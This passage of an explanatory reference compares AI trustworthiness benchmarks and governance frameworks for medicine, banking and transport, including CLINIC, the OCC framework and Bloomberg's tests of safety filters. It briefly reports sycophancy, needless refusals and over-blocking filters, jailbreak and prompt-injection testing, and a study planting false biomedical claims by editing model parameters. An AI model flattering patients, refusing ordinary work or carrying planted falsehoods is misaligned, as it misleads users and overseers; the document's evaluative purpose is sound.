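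The privacy test used questions about patients' marital status and social security numbers. An X-ray shows neither, so the model should decline to answer. Most models answered anyway, and their statements about marital status were usually wrong. This suggests that they were inventing answers rather than leaking records, although a false entry in a patient's file could still cause trouble.

### The same template for scans and road scenes

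AutoTrust, the driving benchmark, uses the same five dimensions as CARES, including the unusually named "trustfulness". *AutoTrust* describes CARES as the work most closely related to it, and Huaxiu Yao co-wrote both papers. Both benchmarks ask models whether they are sure they answered accurately, use the same measures of uncertainty and overconfidence, and measure fairness by comparing accuracy between groups.

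| Dimension | CARES | AutoTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Trustfulness | Correct answers about scans, and awareness of mistakes | Correct answers about road scenes, and awareness of mistakes |
| Safety | Jailbreaks, needless refusals and toxic language | Altered images, false statements and malicious instructions |
| Fairness | The patient's age, sex and race | Descriptions of the driver and car, and differences between other road users |
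| Privacy | Marital status and social security numbers | Identifiable people, number plates and sensitive places |
| Robustness | Noisy images and unfamiliar types of scan | Noise, bad weather, accidents, misspellings and other languages |

One template therefore served both sectors, though AutoTrust replaced most of the safety tests. Reusing the template saved work and made the two benchmarks easier to compare in outline, but their safety scores measure almost entirely different things.

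The shared template also left the same gap in both adaptations, which changed the questions to suit each sector but didn't add a dimension for how badly an error could hurt someone. In CARES, mistaking a harmless mole for melanoma and mistaking melanoma for a harmless mole each count as one wrong answer, though the first might lead to an unnecessary biopsy and the second could delay cancer treatment.

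### CLINIC: 15 languages and 13 models

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 28,800 items in 15 languages, including English, Hindi, Hausa and Somali. It again covers truthfulness, fairness, safety, robustness and privacy. It divides the first three into the same subcategories that TrustGen uses for language models, such as hallucination, stereotypes and jailbreaks.

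The questions draw on MedlinePlus, an American health information service with professional translations, and on documents from the US drug regulator. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and two healthcare professionals rated them 3.9 out of 5 on average for how well they tested the intended dimension. GPT-4o-mini served as a judge, although it was also one of the 13 models tested. The newest of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, so the scores are of little use for judging the latest models.

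Ghosh and colleagues report that models trained for medicine did worse than proprietary general models on most dimensions. The table shows the range for three models of each type in the eight languages with the most training data.

| Test | Proprietary general models | Medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer about an unfamiliar drug | 89.6–94.5% | 29.3–38.9% |
| Resists jailbreaks | 62.1–68.8% | 38.7–39.9% |
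| Refuses to favour a patient because of social group | 54.1–66.7% | 35.6–36.6% |
| Uses gender-neutral words | 42.3–56.5% | 28.5–33.8% |

AutoTrust found a similar pattern for driving models. Both comparisons have the same weakness, because the models differ in more than their specialist training. At least one of the medical models, OpenBioLLM, has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), so a large Google model might outperform it for reasons unrelated to medicine.

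The test with unfamiliar drugs is among the most useful for a pharmacy. Ghosh and colleagues inserted the names of drugs approved in 2025 into medical passages and told each model to refuse if it didn't recognize the drug. But a patient at home wouldn't add that instruction, so a hospital would have to build it into the chatbot and test whether it still worked.

Language made a large difference for some models. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored 90.67% for admitting uncertainty in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 24.50% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. A clinic that tested it only in widely spoken languages could miss this problem.

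Some of the benchmark's measures are poor guides to medical accuracy. To test sycophancy, Ghosh and colleagues compare the model's response *r* with a correct answer *n* and with a sycophantic answer *s* that agrees with the patient's mistake:

score = cos(*r*, *n*) − cos(*r*, *s*)

Cosine similarity compares two texts by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction. Average scores for the 13 models ranged only from 0.005 to 0.087. One reason may be that a model could reverse its advice and barely change its score, because "you can take these tablets together" and "you can't take these tablets together" share nearly all their words.

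Several robustness tests also compare texts by similarity. If a spelling mistake in the question changed the recommended dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the two answers might still receive a high similarity score. A pharmacist would do better to check the drug, dose and frequency separately.

The privacy results also call for caution. Ghosh and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini leaked least in every language group, but in their table the small model Llama 3.2 3B leaked less in all three. The test gives the model a patient's note and asks an indirect question that might prompt it to repeat something private, such as a phone number. Repeating it to the doctor who supplied the note would do much less harm than showing it to another patient, but the test would count both as leaks.

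### Mental health needs different tests

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers only mental health and tests 12 models, both general and specialised. It has eight dimensions: reliability, crisis identification and escalation, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, resistance to sycophancy, and ethics. Crisis identification and escalation has no equivalent among the five dimensions in CARES and CLINIC.

A person who mentions suicide may need a chatbot to recognise the danger and direct them to urgent help. Refusing to discuss the subject could make matters worse, even if the refusal passed a general safety test. Sycophancy is also more serious here, since a model could do great harm by agreeing with a patient that nobody would miss them. Writing new questions for the old dimensions wouldn't have been enough, because the right response involves getting another person to act.

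### What TrustGen adds about medicine

TrustGen has no medical scores, but Huang and colleagues discuss several requirements that its general tests leave out. One is monitoring medical systems during use and comparing their output with clinical safety standards. For automatically written scan reports, they suggest checks against expert annotations and review by specialists. Systems remain difficult to validate for rare conditions because a hospital may have few examples to test them on.

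Medical data cause problems before anyone trains a model. Hospitals store records in different formats, many records are incomplete, and only experts can label some of them reliably. Privacy laws limit sharing, which makes it harder to build datasets that represent many kinds of patient. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a smaller, more private dataset and a larger one that works better for minorities.

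They link explainability to informed consent, arguing that patients have a right to understand the basis of a recommendation. This gives doctors a reason to want explanations even from an accurate model. It also involves transparency, which TrustGen lists as a dimension but doesn't test.

Huang and colleagues discuss accountability, the other untested dimension, in relation to law. They find it unclear whether the developer, the doctor or the hospital is responsible when a model gives a wrong diagnosis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also designed their traditional procedures for products that change less often than AI models do. An approach that follows a product throughout its life could suit models better, but they think it needs further work.

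### The WHO guidance

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) deals with large multimodal models, which can take in and produce more than one type of data, such as text and images. MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports that it contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. The guidance divides the technology by use:

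- diagnosis and clinical care, such as replies to patients' written questions
- use by patients themselves, for example to look into symptoms and treatments
- clerical and administrative work
- medical education, including simulated meetings with patients
- scientific research

Under this division, the same error is judged differently depending on where it occurs. An invented symptom might make a training exercise confusing, but in a patient's record it could lead to the wrong treatment. A benchmark of isolated questions would score both simply as false.

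The guidance also distinguishes design from deployment, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that its recommendations cover both. A company can design a model to give fewer false answers, while a hospital decides whether patients may use it without a nurse. Responsibility can therefore be shared, and a hospital is still responsible if it uses a good model carelessly.

Some of WHO's risks concern the health system rather than a single answer. CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* lists two, neither of which CARES or CLINIC tests. The first is unequal access to the best models because of cost. A model could score perfectly on fairness and still widen inequality if only rich hospitals could afford it. The second is automation bias, in which professionals or patients overlook a machine's errors or hand it decisions they should make themselves.

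Advice can also be accurate but impractical. In an example from AuntMinnie's *WHO*, a health ministry in a poor country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease, and the model describes an approach that only a rich country could provide. Testing the model's medical knowledge wouldn't reveal the problem, because the treatment might work well where people could get it.

WHO gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes a proposal to provide computing power and public datasets to developers who agree to follow ethical principles. This could help smaller developers build models for patients whom large companies neglect. It would also require public money, and poor countries, which might benefit most, have the least to spend.

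### One invented drug interaction, recorded three ways

Suppose a patient asks a hospital chatbot about her blood-pressure and thyroid tablets. The chatbot invents a dangerous interaction between them. She stops taking the thyroid tablets and becomes ill several weeks later.

| Framework | What it would record | Who would need to act |
|---|---|---|
| Aljohani and colleagues' survey | A hallucination, under truthfulness | Researchers and developers, by improving detection and fact-checking |
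| CLINIC | A wrong answer, if the test contained a similar question | Nobody directly, though a developer could retrain the model or a hospital could reject it |
| WHO guidance | A risk of patients using the model themselves, made worse if they or staff trust it too readily | The company, the hospital and the government |

The survey is the most useful for finding a technical remedy. One method it covers, semantic entropy, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

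*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If the chatbot warned of an interaction in five of ten answers and found none in the other five, *H* would be about 0.69, and the hospital could send the question to a pharmacist. If it invented the same interaction all ten times, *H* would be 0 and the method would miss the error. Checking the answer against a database of known interactions could catch the error in both cases. Aljohani and colleagues also recommend real-time fact-checking against structured knowledge.

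One CLINIC test fits this mistake quite well. Each question offers several convincing but false options, and the right answer is "none of the above". A question might list three supposed dangers of taking the two drugs together. One wrong answer in 500 such questions would lower the model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, whether the tablets were essential medicine or vitamins.

The WHO guidance also covers the companies, hospitals and governments responsible for how a model is built, used and regulated. The company could design the chatbot to look up interactions, the hospital could tell patients not to stop a medicine before speaking to a pharmacist, and the government could set standards for both. But a general recommendation doesn't specify how many false warnings are acceptable. The hospital would also need incident reports to discover that the patient became ill, since neither the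 survey nor the benchmark tracks what happens to her after she goes home.

### Whether good scores mean safe care

CARES and CLINIC give good reasons to reject some models, but they don't show that a high-scoring model is safe in practice, because neither compares its scores with patient outcomes. Aljohani and colleagues also acknowledge that their survey has little practical information about real-world deployment.

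Research in the survey suggests that a high score can mislead in several ways. MedFuzz altered questions from a medical exam and found that small changes could considerably reduce performance. In an attack study, changing just 1.1% of a model's parameters planted false biomedical claims but left general performance intact, so a hospital that repeated only its usual tests might not notice.

A hospital's changes to a model can also make the model's published benchmark scores less relevant. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most medical benchmarks test models as their developers supply them. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, or connects it to a drug database, has a different system to test.

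Human behaviour could even cause a model with a much better test score to let more wrong advice reach patients. If one model gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, but pharmacists expect mistakes and catch 90% of them, wrong advice reaches patients in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases. If a second model is wrong in only 1% of cases, but pharmacists trust it so much that they catch just 40% of its errors, wrong advice reaches patients in 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.6% of cases.

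A more accurate model will often be safer, and these figures are invented, but a hospital can measure real ones. It could first run the chatbot without showing its advice to patients and have pharmacists record serious errors. It could then run a small supervised trial to count the errors staff missed and check whether any patients changed their treatment as a result. For a drug-interaction chatbot, the number of patients who wrongly stopped a medicine would be better evidence of safety than a slightly higher benchmark score.

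## Finance: risk categories joined to bank supervision

Banks had official guidance on checking computer models long before they used chatbots. American bank supervisors therefore start from "model risk", roughly the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. In 2026 they replaced their main guidance on model risk, the US Treasury released a version of NIST's framework for financial firms, and one supervisor wrote a separate AI guide for its examiners.

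### Model risk and the April 2026 guidance

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 car loans of $10,000 each because its model predicts that 2% of the borrowers will default. If 5% default, the bank has 50 bad loans instead of the 20 it expected, and could lose up to $300,000 more than planned. A sound model can also cause losses if the bank misuses it, for example by using the car-loan model to approve mortgages.

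The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, and defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models.

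Under SR 26-2, a model's risk depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk reflects the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that helps price every mortgage needs much stricter oversight than one that forecasts demand for meeting rooms.

To validate the car-loan model, experts would examine its design and assumptions, compare its predictions with the number of borrowers who defaulted, and keep monitoring it as the economy changed. SR 26-2 also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get the model changed.

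The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

### Why generative AI falls outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, remain within its scope. For tools outside that scope, each bank has to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices.

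Generative models also fit the guidance poorly. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which a bank can check against later outcomes. Later outcomes won't show whether a chatbot summarised a 90-page loan agreement correctly, so someone has to check the summary by reading the agreement.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), however, classifies hallucination and biased or toxic output as model risks, and proposes handling them through the stages of a bank's existing process for managing model risk. It warns that a model may get a trend right but the figures badly wrong. A reader who knows that a company's profits rose might not notice that a summary gives the wrong amount.

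An article in American Banker criticizes the new guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. The OCC (2026) wrote in its bulletin on the guidance that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to Quartz (2026), so banks had to answer questions about systems that the supervisors' main guidance didn't cover.

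### From NIST's functions to 230 control objectives

Financial firms already had another document to work from, the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services* reports that the Treasury announced it on 18 February 2026, together with a shared lexicon of AI terms. According to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), the partnership behind the framework included executives from over 100 financial institutions as well as federal, state and international authorities.

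The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, helped to develop the framework, which keeps NIST's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and their categories and subcategories. It adds 230 control objectives, each of which describes a result that a firm's controls should achieve. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF*, the framework also includes a questionnaire to establish how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix that links the objectives to risks and to principles of trustworthy AI, and a guide that explains how to use them. A separate reference guide gives examples of controls and of evidence that they work, according to *US Treasury publishes AI risk Guidebook for financial institutions* (2026).

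The questionnaire determines which objectives a firm should consider. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the matrix sorts them by stage of adoption, so a firm can add controls as it uses more AI. A credit union that only uses a supplier's software to summarise meetings would start with fewer objectives than a large bank that uses AI throughout its business. This should help small firms, which might otherwise have to consider all 230 at once. But a stage describes a whole firm, so a small bank with a single AI system should still look at the objectives for later stages if that system can move customers' money.

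The table shows how a general aim from NIST could become tasks for a bank whose chatbot explains overdraft fees. The last three rows are an invented example.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| NIST function | Measure: test and assess the risks |
| NIST subcategory | Measure 2.5: show that the system is valid and reliable |
| Risk statement | The chatbot may give fees that differ from the bank's terms |
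| Control objective | The bank checks the accuracy of fee answers before launch and after each update |
| Control and evidence | Staff compare 500 answers with the current list of fees, and a named manager signs the results |

Suppose staff find 15 wrong answers, an error rate of 3%. If customers ask 40,000 questions about fees each month, the chatbot would give misleading answers to about 1,200 of those questions. The bank has a legal duty not to deceive customers about fees, whether or not it adopts a voluntary framework. The control objective adds a test that can reveal the problem before launch and requires a manager to decide what to do about it.

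The framework may need updating soon because KPMG lists SR 11-7 among its sources, and supervisors replaced that guidance two months after the Treasury's announcement. A bank can keep using the controls, but it should check whether any of them rely on expectations that supervisors have dropped.

### The Comptroller's framework for bank examiners

The OCC, which supervises national banks and federal savings associations, filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. The framework gives examiners a way to review AI in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 still covers the rest.

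"Super intelligence" here means AI, as it does in NIST's recent documents, so the term covers even a basic customer service chatbot. The OCC's definition also includes the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", which adds little for an examiner because a system's promise can't be inspected.

The framework creates no new obligations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot misquotes an overdraft fee, the bank would record a compliance or operational problem to which AI contributed. Banks will probably study the framework anyway, since it shows them what an examiner may ask.

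The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column gives invented questions about an agent that refunds disputed card payments.

| Pillar | Components | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it refund a payment of any size? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it refunds a fraudster? |
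| Control | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Who has to approve a large refund? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human control, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for its mistakes? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff handle refunds if it fails? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Can an auditor reconstruct a decision? |

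On human control, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. If a bank's AI agent made 2,000 refunds a day and each approval took three minutes, approving them all would take staff 100 hours a day. The bank might therefore require approval only for refunds above $500 and monitor the rest. The framework allows this because the level of control can depend on the volume of work, the consequences of an error and how easily staff can reverse it.

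### Risk tiers based on consequences

The OCC also suggests, as an illustration, that banks sort uses of AI into risk tiers by their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors, including the sensitivity of the data and whether the system's decisions are explainable.

Technical sophistication matters less than what a system can do. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and treats complexity as a source of inherent risk. A bank that examined only its "models" could therefore miss the simple agent.

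The OCC's approach seems better for agents, because customers lose the same amount whether a complicated program or a simple one empties their account. Complexity still matters because it can make errors harder to find. The November framework also brings back some of what the April guidance left out by including model risk management among its components. Morrison Foerster notes that some of the older principles may be useful for validating and monitoring generative systems, if they are adapted for models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating.

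### Fourteen kinds of risky content

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) list things a financial chatbot shouldn't say, which neither the Treasury's framework nor the OCC's does. Most of the researchers work at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software. Their taxonomy is for investment managers, brokers, investment banks and the companies that supply their technology. It leaves out consumer finance, including credit scoring.

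The team started from these firms' legal duties in handling information, communicating with clients and investing, and arrived at fourteen categories. Two, for risks specific to a jurisdiction or a product, are placeholders for each firm to fill in. The table shows the other twelve, with the share of risky requests that four general-purpose safety filters caught at their standard settings.

| Category | Example or meaning | Caught |
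|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive business or personal information | 1–14% |
| Counterfactual narrative | Claims that rest on a false premise | 4–16% |
| Defamation | False statements that damage a reputation | 2–12% |
| Discrimination | Openly biased language, or content with a biased effect | 0–50% |
| Financial services impartiality | Advice on what to trade or which broker to use | 0–32% |
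| Financial services misconduct | Market manipulation, bribery or use of inside information | 16–43% |
| Irrelevance | Requests unrelated to finance | 6–13% |
| Non-financial advice | Medical, legal, career or relationship advice | Tested with irrelevance |
| Offensive language | Vulgarity | 15–43% |
| Personally identifiable information | Addresses, passport numbers or health conditions | 0–41% |
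| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | Attempts to get around the system's limits | 4–17% |
| Social media headline risk | Violence, drugs, self-harm and other subjects that could embarrass the firm | 23–46% |

In these figures, a request counts as caught even if the filter named the wrong category. The figures for discrimination mean little because only ten test requests were in that category.

### How much the filters missed

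A safety filter is a separate program that checks users' requests to a model or the model's answers. Gehrmann and colleagues tested four filters built on language models: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma. The test data came from four exercises in which specialists in finance, AI and security tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained people labelled most of the items, and the majority label was used. The data contained 10,400 requests, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe.

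The researchers first used each filter as its developer recommended and then added the missing financial categories to its instructions. They also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block.

| Filter | Unsafe requests caught, standard | Unsafe requests caught, with financial categories | Ordinary questions blocked, standard | Ordinary questions blocked, with financial categories |
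|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

At standard settings, the filters missed between 78% and 93% of the unsafe requests and between 88% and 99% of the models' unsafe answers, which tended to be longer and subtler. Adding the financial categories made little difference to three of the filters. ShieldGemma improved, but it also blocked about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions.

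This many false alarms would make a filter unusable. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, as in an example in the paper, a million requests would include 100 malicious ones. At the rates in the table, ShieldGemma would catch about 35 of them and block about 328,000 legitimate requests, or more than 9,000 for each malicious request it stopped.

### Why a harmless question can be risky for a broker

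One request in the test was "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a fund that tracks the American stock market. Nearly all the filters let the question through, and it is fairly harmless in an ordinary chatbot. But a firm that recommends investments must have a reasonable basis for the recommendation and make sure it suits the client. If its chatbot replies "yes" to a retired client who needs the money next month, the firm may have broken the rules, even if the market rises.

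Some general taxonomies cover financial advice. AIR 2024 has a category for advice in heavily regulated industries, and Llama Guard 3 uses a taxonomy from the industry group MLCommons that includes specialised advice. MLCommons allows a model to give such advice if it adds a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that this rule may suit the provider of a general chatbot but not a regulated firm. Even so, Llama Guard 3 caught 32% of the requests in the impartiality category, far more than the other three did, so having a related category seems to help.

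The researchers think the filters did poorly with added instructions because they were trained on other definitions of risk. That is plausible but can't explain everything, since the filters also missed more than half of the requests about violence, drugs and similar subjects that their own taxonomies mostly cover. People in finance may phrase these requests in less familiar ways.

General filters can also be too strict for finance. An analyst may need to ask whether a company has used child labour, a subject that a general taxonomy might treat as dangerous. The researchers therefore want financial experts to help decide what a filter should block.

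The results are good evidence against installing a general filter in a financial product without testing it, but they don't show that a filter trained for finance would fail, because the researchers changed only the filters' instructions and didn't retrain them on financial examples. All four filters are also old by now. The researchers didn't use Prompt Guard, a separate tool for detecting jailbreaks, although jailbreaks and similar attacks were the largest category of unsafe requests. They also counted the 454 irrelevant requests as unsafe, so a filter lost points for letting through a harmless request for a poem.

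The taxonomy covers only risks that are visible in a single piece of content, a gap that Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge. If many investment firms used the same model and it favoured the same shares, each answer might look reasonable while the whole market became less stable. A supervisor would have to look across firms to detect this risk.

### One set of guidelines in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and match their efforts to the level of risk. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms can implement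 them in phases.

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to an American bank's generative chatbot. The bank can consult a voluntary framework from the Treasury and a document from the OCC, though the OCC doesn't expect the bank to use it. A bank in Singapore has a single set of supervisory expectations. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the bank remains accountable for the service if it buys the chatbot from a supplier.

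The American approach, with 230 control objectives, gives banks more detailed guidance than a few broad expectations would. AI agents remain a problem in both countries. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

### Do detailed controls measure safety or paperwork?

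The law firm Lowenstein favours the Treasury framework's detail, arguing that many of its objectives concern specific system behaviour, name who is responsible and call for evidence that can withstand an audit. The firm also expects state regulators to look to such guidance for good practice, even if federal supervision becomes less aggressive.

In *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026), Nikhil Goel, an engineer at the security company Theom.ai, argues that an AI agent should include the employee's identity in every request, so that the records lead back to a person. It shouldn't receive a blanket copy of the employee's permissions. Theom.ai sells products in this area, but the advice is sensible, and a bank can test it by telling the agent to open a file that the employee isn't allowed to see.

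The objection is that examiners may end up checking documents instead of systems. RiskTemplate (2026), a blog for practitioners, describes examiners using the 2011 guidance as a checklist and citing banks for gaps such as missing validation documents. The OCC has acknowledged a related problem at small banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC corrected misinterpretations of its guidance and confirmed that community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

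The strength of this objection depends on what a bank accepts as evidence. If a control objective calls for a filter against risky content, a bank could install ShieldGemma at its standard settings and mark the objective as complete based on proof of installation, although the filter missed 90% of the unsafe requests in the Bloomberg test. The bank would discover this problem if it instead had to record how many unsafe requests the filter caught and how many ordinary ones it blocked.

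Better evidence costs more, and a small bank may not be able to afford it for every objective. It could test the systems that can move money or advise customers, and accept simpler records for one that summarises meetings.

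## Where the frameworks agree, conflict and leave gaps

A transit agency might test its chatbot with TrustLLM, choose safeguards from NIST's Generative AI Profile and consult the list for transport planning. To combine the results, it would need a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. Privacy, fairness and resistance to attack are easy to match. "Safety" and "responsibility" are harder because the words mean different things in different frameworks. Three of the six frameworks compared here have no category for an AI agent that acts without authorisation.

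### A crosswalk of six frameworks

The table covers TrustLLM, the general survey by Fan and colleagues, the transport planning list that Da and colleagues based on it, NIST's profile, the seven domains of the MIT repository, and the driving benchmark AutoTrust. A match is exact if the concern is the main subject of at least one category. It is partial if a category covers only part of the concern or combines it with others. The matches are judgments made for this reference, and another reader could reasonably change some of them.

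| Concern | TrustLLM | Fan | Da | NIST profile | MIT domains | AutoTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Exact: truthfulness | Absent | Partial: reliability | Exact: confabulation | Exact: misinformation | Exact: trustfulness |
| Hostile inputs | Partial: safety | Exact: security | Exact: security | Partial: information security | Partial: privacy and security | Exact: safety |
| Unusual or noisy inputs | Exact: robustness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: AI system safety | Exact: robustness |
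| Leaks of personal data | Exact: privacy | Partial: privacy | Exact: privacy | Exact: data privacy | Partial: privacy and security | Exact: privacy |
| Unequal treatment | Exact: fairness | Partial: fairness | Exact: fairness | Exact: harmful bias | Partial: discrimination and toxicity | Exact: fairness |
| Toxic or dangerous content | Partial: safety | Partial: fairness | Absent | Exact: three categories | Partial: discrimination and toxicity | Absent |
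| Injury from a malfunction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: confabulation | Partial: AI system safety | Absent |
| Explaining outputs | Partial: transparency | Absent | Exact: explainability | Absent | Partial: AI system safety | Absent |
| Tracing AI content | Absent | Exact: responsibility | Exact: responsibility | Partial: information integrity | Absent | Absent |
| An organisation that answers for the system | Exact: accountability | Absent | Absent | Partial: value chain | Partial: socioeconomic and environmental harm | Absent |
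| Relying on AI too much | Absent | Absent | Absent | Exact: human-AI configuration | Exact: human-computer interaction | Absent |
| Environmental damage | Absent | Absent | Absent | Exact: environmental impacts | Partial: socioeconomic and environmental harm | Absent |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | Partial: machine ethics | Absent | Absent | Partial: information security | Partial: AI system safety | Absent |

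All six frameworks cover leaks of personal data, unequal treatment and hostile inputs, and five cover false output. Only NIST and MIT cover overreliance and environmental damage, since the other four focus on how a model behaves and include little about its effects on users and society.

The MIT domains match 12 of the 13 concerns, but only two exactly, because the domains are broad. Using the repository's 24 subdomains would make several of the partial matches exact because privacy, for example, has its own subdomain.

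Marking a risk "absent" can also mislead. NIST's profile doesn't list unexplained outputs as a risk, but the framework it builds on includes "explainable and interpretable" among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. An agency that follows both documents will still encounter explainability.

### How much TrustLLM and the transport list overlap

A simple measure of overlap divides the number of categories two lists share by the number of distinct categories in both. TrustLLM has eight dimensions and Da's list has six, so with *m* matches the overlap is

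*m* / (8 + 6 − *m*)

The two lists share only the labels "privacy" and "fairness", which is 2 out of 12 distinct labels (0.17), so they look almost unrelated. Matching each of Da's dimensions to a different TrustLLM dimension by meaning gives 6 matches out of 8 categories (0.75).

| Da | TrustLLM | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Privacy | Good: both cover leaks of personal data |
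| Explainability | Transparency | Fair: reasons for a recommendation, against information about a model and its outputs |
| Fairness | Fairness | Doubtful: access to good routes and services, against stereotypes and insults |
| Security | Safety | Doubtful: both include attacks, but TrustLLM adds toxic content |
| Reliability | Truthfulness | Doubtful: a forecast's uncertainty, against the accuracy of a statement |
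| Responsibility | Accountability | Poor: the origin of a text, against a duty to justify one's conduct |

Rejecting only the last match lowers the overlap to 5/9, or 0.56. Rejecting reliability as well lowers it to 4/10, or 0.40, and rejecting security too lowers it to 3/11, or 0.27. Someone can therefore match generously to show that experts agree, or count only identical labels to justify a new framework. Counting labels can also overstate agreement, because "fairness" has a different meaning in each list. Readers need to see the matches to interpret a published overlap figure.

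### One word, several meanings

**Safety.** TrustLLM defines a safe model as one that avoids unsafe and illegal output and keeps its conversations healthy. NIST's definition concerns danger to people, property and the environment. A station chatbot that politely directs a passenger across live tracks could meet TrustLLM's definition but not NIST's. Pu and colleagues cover both by defining safety as preventing unacceptable harm from a system's outputs or actions. A benchmark of written answers can test only part of that, so a high safety score is not evidence about the risk of railway collisions.

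The frameworks classify deliberate attacks differently. TrustLLM puts them under safety and reserves robustness for ordinary problems, such as typing errors and unfamiliar kinds of question. Fan and Da put attacks under security. In *Trustworthy LLMs*, Liu and colleagues put prompt attacks under robustness, and *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) repeats their scheme. A supplier may therefore advertise a high robustness score without having tested its model against attacks.

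**Hallucination.** An invented bus time is a failure of truthfulness in TrustLLM and of reliability in Liu and colleagues' survey, while NIST calls it confabulation. *AI Risk Atlas*, an IBM catalogue (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), lists it under robustness. "Reliability" is the most confusing of these headings because Liu and colleagues use it for correct, truthful and consistent output with suitable confidence, while NIST uses it for performing without failure. An engineer might call a chatbot reliable because it never crashes, even if it repeatedly gives the wrong bus time.

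For Fan and Da, responsibility mostly means that people can recognise AI-generated content and trace it to a model. The closest dimension in TrustLLM is accountability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to an authority. Pu and colleagues also require clearly assigned responsibility for decisions and their consequences, and they treat audits and redress as part of governance. A watermark can help identify AI-generated content, but it doesn't meet these other requirements.

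### Two cases coded under every framework

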